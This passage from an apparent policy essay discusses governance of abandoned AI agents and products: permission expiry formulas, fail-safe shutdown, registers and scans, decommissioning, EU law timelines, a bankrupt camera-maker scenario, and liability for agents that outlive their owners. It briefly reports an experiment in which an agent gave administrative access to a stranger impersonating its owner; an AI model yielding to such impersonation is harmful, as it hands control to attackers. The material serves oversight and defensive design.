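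The purpose line may be the most useful part. If the clerk had written "enter new invoices for payment", the company would have had a reason to deny the agent permission to change bank details. Denying that permission would have prevented the fraud even with the agent still running.

A named owner can leave, so each agent also needs someone to take over as owner. Passing agents to the departed person's manager is easy to automate, but a manager might inherit forty agents without understanding any of them. A transfer could therefore bring an agent's expiry date forward to, say, two weeks away, so that the new owner has to decide whether to renew it.

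Short permissions cost more in renewals, while long ones leave an orphaned agent with access for longer. If owners leave at random moments, a permission lasting L days has on average half its length left to run. The yearly cost per agent is then roughly

cost = c × 365 ÷ L + q × h × L ÷ 2

Here c is the cost of a renewal, q the yearly chance that the owner leaves without handing over, and h the expected harm from each day without an owner. The cost is lowest at

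L = √(730 × c ÷ (q × h))

Suppose a renewal costs €10 of staff time, q is 20% and h is €5. The best length is then about 85 days. For an agent that can pay suppliers, h might be €50, which shortens the best length to 27 days. These numbers are invented, but because the formula takes a square root, a tenfold error in estimating the harm changes the best length only about threefold.

Expiry dates protect against abandoned agents only if somebody reads each renewal request, which a manager approving forty at once is not doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop mechanism is unproven until someone has used or tested it. A company could test its own by letting a few harmless agents expire and seeing who reports a problem.

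### Systems that must not stop suddenly

Suppose an AI agent adjusts the pumps at a water company and its permission runs out at 3 a.m. Switching everything off could do more harm than letting the agent keep running. A safer design would stop the agent from changing settings or installing software, keep the pumps at their last safe setting, and alert a staffed control room.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers the security of connected products, recognises this problem. It requires makers to protect essential functions even after an incident, where their risk assessment shows that this applies. It doesn't require automatic updates in industrial networks, where an update could interfere with operations.

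The last safe setting may not stay safe if demand changes, so someone has to be able to run the pumps by hand. After years of automation, staff may not know how. Frimpong recommends interviewing operators and checking for gaps in their training when an organisation withdraws an AI system. A water company would do better to do this while the agent is still working.

### Registers and scans

A register is worth the effort for agents that can move money, control equipment, read confidential files or change records other people rely on, but not for an agent that only summarises the canteen menu. American licensees spend seven minutes on each report to the radioactive source register. At that rate, a company that reported on each of its 200 higher-risk agents twice a year would need about 47 hours a year.

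The register will miss any agent that nobody reports, and a harmless agent may gain new access later. A company controls its own keys, so it can reduce both problems by issuing them only to registered agents. A government could not do the same for every home computer, and a public list of who runs which model would seriously intrude on privacy.

Scanning can find orphaned agents that the register misses. Software can compare the owners of active keys with the current staff list every night, at little cost. But most agents have an owner, so false alarms can outnumber real finds. Suppose 30 of 1,000 agents are orphans, and a scan flags 90% of the orphans and 5% of the rest. It would flag 27 orphans and about 49 agents with an owner. Shutting down every flagged agent would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, so a flag should lead to a message first and a shutdown only if nobody replies.

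### Retiring a system properly

Frimpong's decommissioning protocol has thirteen steps, numbered 0 to 12. The organisation first defines what will trigger withdrawal, to prevent "silent abandonment", and authorises the withdrawal in writing. It then freezes the record of the system's decisions, reviews incidents and near misses, and checks whether the system's outputs have contaminated other records. People with unresolved complaints can still challenge past decisions. At step 9, the organisation names an officer responsible for the remaining risk.

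The protocol suits a benefits agency better than a furniture wholesaler, for which thirteen steps would probably cost more than an invoice agent saves. It also omits cancelling the system's keys, the most urgent task when shutting down an agent, and by step 9 the people who understood the system may have left. A short version for ordinary agents could start with naming the officer, then include cancelling every key, looking for other programs the agent started, and keeping the logs.

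Frimpong concedes that organisations have little reason to adopt the protocol voluntarily, because following it means recording evidence that others could use against them. He expects it to spread only if large buyers put it in their contracts or regulators require it, and if the law gives honest disclosure some protection, as aviation law does for incident reports. Even then, a company about to close has little to fear from losing a contract.

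### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU has two main laws that bear on abandoned AI, and the most relevant parts of both are not yet in force:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other AI Act rules |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers of connected products must report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for listed high-risk uses |
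| 11 December 2027 | Remaining Cyber Resilience Act duties, including support periods |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The AI Act dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, so providers now have longer to comply. Only one of the standards had appeared by October. European Parliament researchers date the amendment's adoption to 29 May, but EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mainly provided more time.

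Under the AI Act's original 2024 text, providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and correct, disable, withdraw or recall any that break the rules. The text sets no minimum period for security updates. If a provider goes bankrupt, each country must ensure that authorities can still access the technical documents, but nobody has to run or repair the system.

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to deal with security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Makers must also tell buyers the month and year when support ends, and keep each update available for at least ten years. Products sold before that December date are exempt from these requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later, but their makers must still report exploited flaws and severe incidents.

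Under the Act, a manufacturer that closes only has to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers. The Act encourages manufacturers to consider releasing their source code when support ends, but doesn't require it. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, but they do little to deter a company with no money left.

The Act treats free software more lightly. It largely exempts volunteers who publish a program without making money from it. Foundations that support such programs for commercial use need a security policy and must cooperate with authorities, but can't be fined. A company that builds free software into a product it sells must deal with the software's flaws itself and share its fixes with the maintainers.

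This seems a sensible division, since the company earns the money and many volunteers would probably stop publishing if they owed users five years of support. But it leaves a gap when the volunteers leave and no company sells a product based on their work. The Act also fits open-weight models poorly, because it defines software as computer code, which may not include a file of weights, and a model whose licence forbids certain uses wouldn't count as free software.

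The United States relies more on voluntary guidance. The risk framework from its standards agency, NIST, covers decommissioning. According to Frimpong, the framework already works almost like a requirement in regulated industries. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable American framework specifically for open-weight models. The SCIM extension for registering agents was still a draft that year.

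None of these product rules would have covered the invoice agent. The wholesaler never sold it, so it was not a product on the market, and entering invoices is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses. For agents like this, a company's own rules matter more than European product law.

### Ten thousand cameras without a maker

Suppose a European company sells 10,000 home cameras for €200 each. Each camera sends video to the company's servers, receives updates over the internet and runs a small model that distinguishes people from animals. The company goes bankrupt, and a month later a researcher finds a flaw that lets strangers watch the video.

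The company signs each update with a secret key, and the cameras reject any update without a valid signature. Nobody can fix the flaw through the normal update system without that key, and a thief who obtained it could install anything on all 10,000 cameras.

If the company sold the cameras in 2026 and failed in early 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act would give their owners almost no protection. The duty to report exploited flaws would apply, but the company responsible for reporting them would no longer exist. Anyone else may report the flaw voluntarily. The administrator handling the bankruptcy might hold the key, and would probably treat it as an asset to sell.

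Suppose the company sold the cameras in January 2028 and failed two years later, with three years of support left. The company would have to warn authorities and customers before closing, and shops that learned of the closure would have to pass the warning on. Authorities could order a recall, but the Act creates no fund to pay for one.

Shops may have to do more than warn people. From December 2027, a seller who knows that a product doesn't comply must make sure that someone corrects, withdraws or recalls it. It is unclear whether this duty covers flaws found after the maker has gone, and no court can have ruled on it yet. If it does cover such flaws, a large retailer could be the only solvent company with a duty to act, though it still couldn't write a fix without the key.

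| | Sold in 2026 | Sold in January 2028 | With a funded custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must warn owners? | Nobody under the Act | The maker, then the shops | The custodian, through the shops |
| Who can patch? | Whoever has the key | Whoever has the key | The custodian |
| Who can disable? | Each owner, or whoever has the key | The same; authorities can order a recall | The custodian, within limits |
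| Who pays? | Mostly the owners | Owners, perhaps shops | The maker's deposit or a shared fund |

The custodian would be an organisation named before the first sale, with a copy of the source code and the means to send updates. Funding the maintenance is harder. If it cost €70,000 a year for part of an engineer's time and a server, three years would cost €210,000, or €21 per camera, about a tenth of the camera's price.

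One software fix serves every camera of the same model, so the cost hardly depends on how many the company sold, whereas every additional radioactive source adds to the cost. A maker with only 1,000 cameras would have to set aside €210 for each, more than the camera's price. A shared fund would suit small firms better. If one maker in ten failed with three years of support left, the average cost for companies the size of the camera maker would be €2.10 per camera. As with insurance for radioactive sources, the fund would struggle to cover its costs if many makers failed in the same year.

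A cheaper plan would be for the maker to write and sign a final update before selling any cameras. This update would cut the camera's internet connection but leave local recording on. The custodian would hold the update file instead of the secret key. The update couldn't repair unknown flaws, but it could stop strangers from watching over the internet, and anyone who stole the file could use it only to disconnect cameras.

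### Attackers, privacy and repair

A burglar could use even a limited off switch to disable cameras. Hospitals and care homes could lose a camera they depend on, and criminals could demand money not to use the switch. The custodian could send the final update to 500 cameras a day, so that a mistake or attack noticed within a day would affect only 5% of all the cameras. The full rollout would take 20 days, which may be too slow if strangers are already watching through the cameras. Owners who can't do without a camera also need enough warning to replace it.

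If the custodian holds the secret key itself, it can split the key among five organisations so that any three can sign an update together. Suppose each has a 5% chance of losing its share, independently of the others. The chance of losing at least three, which would make signing impossible, is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

That compares with 5% for a single holder. The same calculation works for theft, since an attacker would also need three shares. The advantage disappears if all five organisations use the same storage company.

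An attacker might also pretend to be the new custodian. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, one agent handed over administrative access to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. A device should therefore accept a new custodian only if the request carries a signature it can verify.

Custody also raises privacy problems, because anyone who can update a camera can install software to spy on its owner. The custodian shouldn't receive the old videos. The shops already know who bought the cameras, so they could send warnings without giving the custodian a customer list. Under the European Union's new rules, owners will generally be able to permanently erase all data and settings from a device, but someone would still have to delete any copies on a bankrupt company's servers.

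Some owners would rather repair their camera than have it disconnected, but the signature check that stops thieves from installing their own software also stops these owners. A reasonable compromise would be to let someone holding the camera press a button and install other software, after a clear warning, while the camera still rejects unsigned software sent over the internet. Volunteers could then keep old cameras working, much as some owners did with the Moxie robot.

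The law could discourage companies from offering the same help. A firm that substantially modifies a camera and sells it takes on a manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, or for the whole camera if the change affects the camera's overall security. A security fix alone probably doesn't count as substantial, but a new AI model that gives the camera another purpose might. Makers of replacement software would need clear guidance before they took on abandoned products.

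### When there is nobody to sue

When a ship's owner is hard to find, maritime law has long let a court arrest the ship itself and, if nobody comes to defend it, sell the ship or its cargo to pay the claim. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests similar treatment for an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner. A court could seize the agent's money or have its software "arrested". The agent would need a fixed address for legal purposes, such as an entry in an official register or a cryptographic identity.

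This doesn't require anyone to believe that the agent is conscious, and nobody believes that a ship is. But unlike a ship, which is valuable and can be in only one harbour at a time, an agent may have copies of its software elsewhere and almost no money in its wallet. If the hypothetical agent with $5,000 caused $50,000 of damage, its victims would recover at most a tenth of that.

An owner could also deliberately use an agent with little money to avoid liability. Leibo and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, and an AI developer might benefit if courts pursued the agent instead of the company that built it. A safer version of the proposal would let victims sue the agent only in addition to any person or company responsible, and would require agents that hold money to carry insurance.

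Insurance could also help when there is nothing worth seizing. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) looks at how other risky fields compensate victims, especially when harm crosses borders. Some use strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove fault. Others use shared funds, or private insurance with the state covering losses too large for insurers, as with nuclear accidents. Insurers are already testing policies for losses caused by chatbot errors.

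Tran doesn't propose a particular scheme, and questions whether taxpayers should cover private AI risks that bring no clear public benefit. A levy on companies that host agents would partly meet that objection. But a fund pays out only after harm has occurred, and somebody still has to find the agent and cancel its access keys.

### Checks before nobody can take it back

For open-weight models, most of these controls come too late. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach, in which developers release a model openly only with credible evidence that they can manage its risks, and otherwise restrict access. A single rule would not suit every model. Among the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to danger, but a hobbyist's small translation model hardly needs the same tests as a model that can break into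 networks.

The tests should cover the model with its safeguards removed, since users can remove them after downloading it. Developers could also take a few easy steps for every release, such as naming a contact for reports of flaws and saying how long they will publish fixes. None of this would let developers recall a copy, but users would know when the fixes would end.

Stricter tests take time and money, and a careful developer may lose users to a less careful one. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, because they have no common standard.

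Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor inside each leading laboratory with the power to stop dangerous releases. They acknowledge that once a model's weights are public, there is no company for the supervisor to work inside. They leave it to open-model developers to say what independent scrutiny would look like for them.
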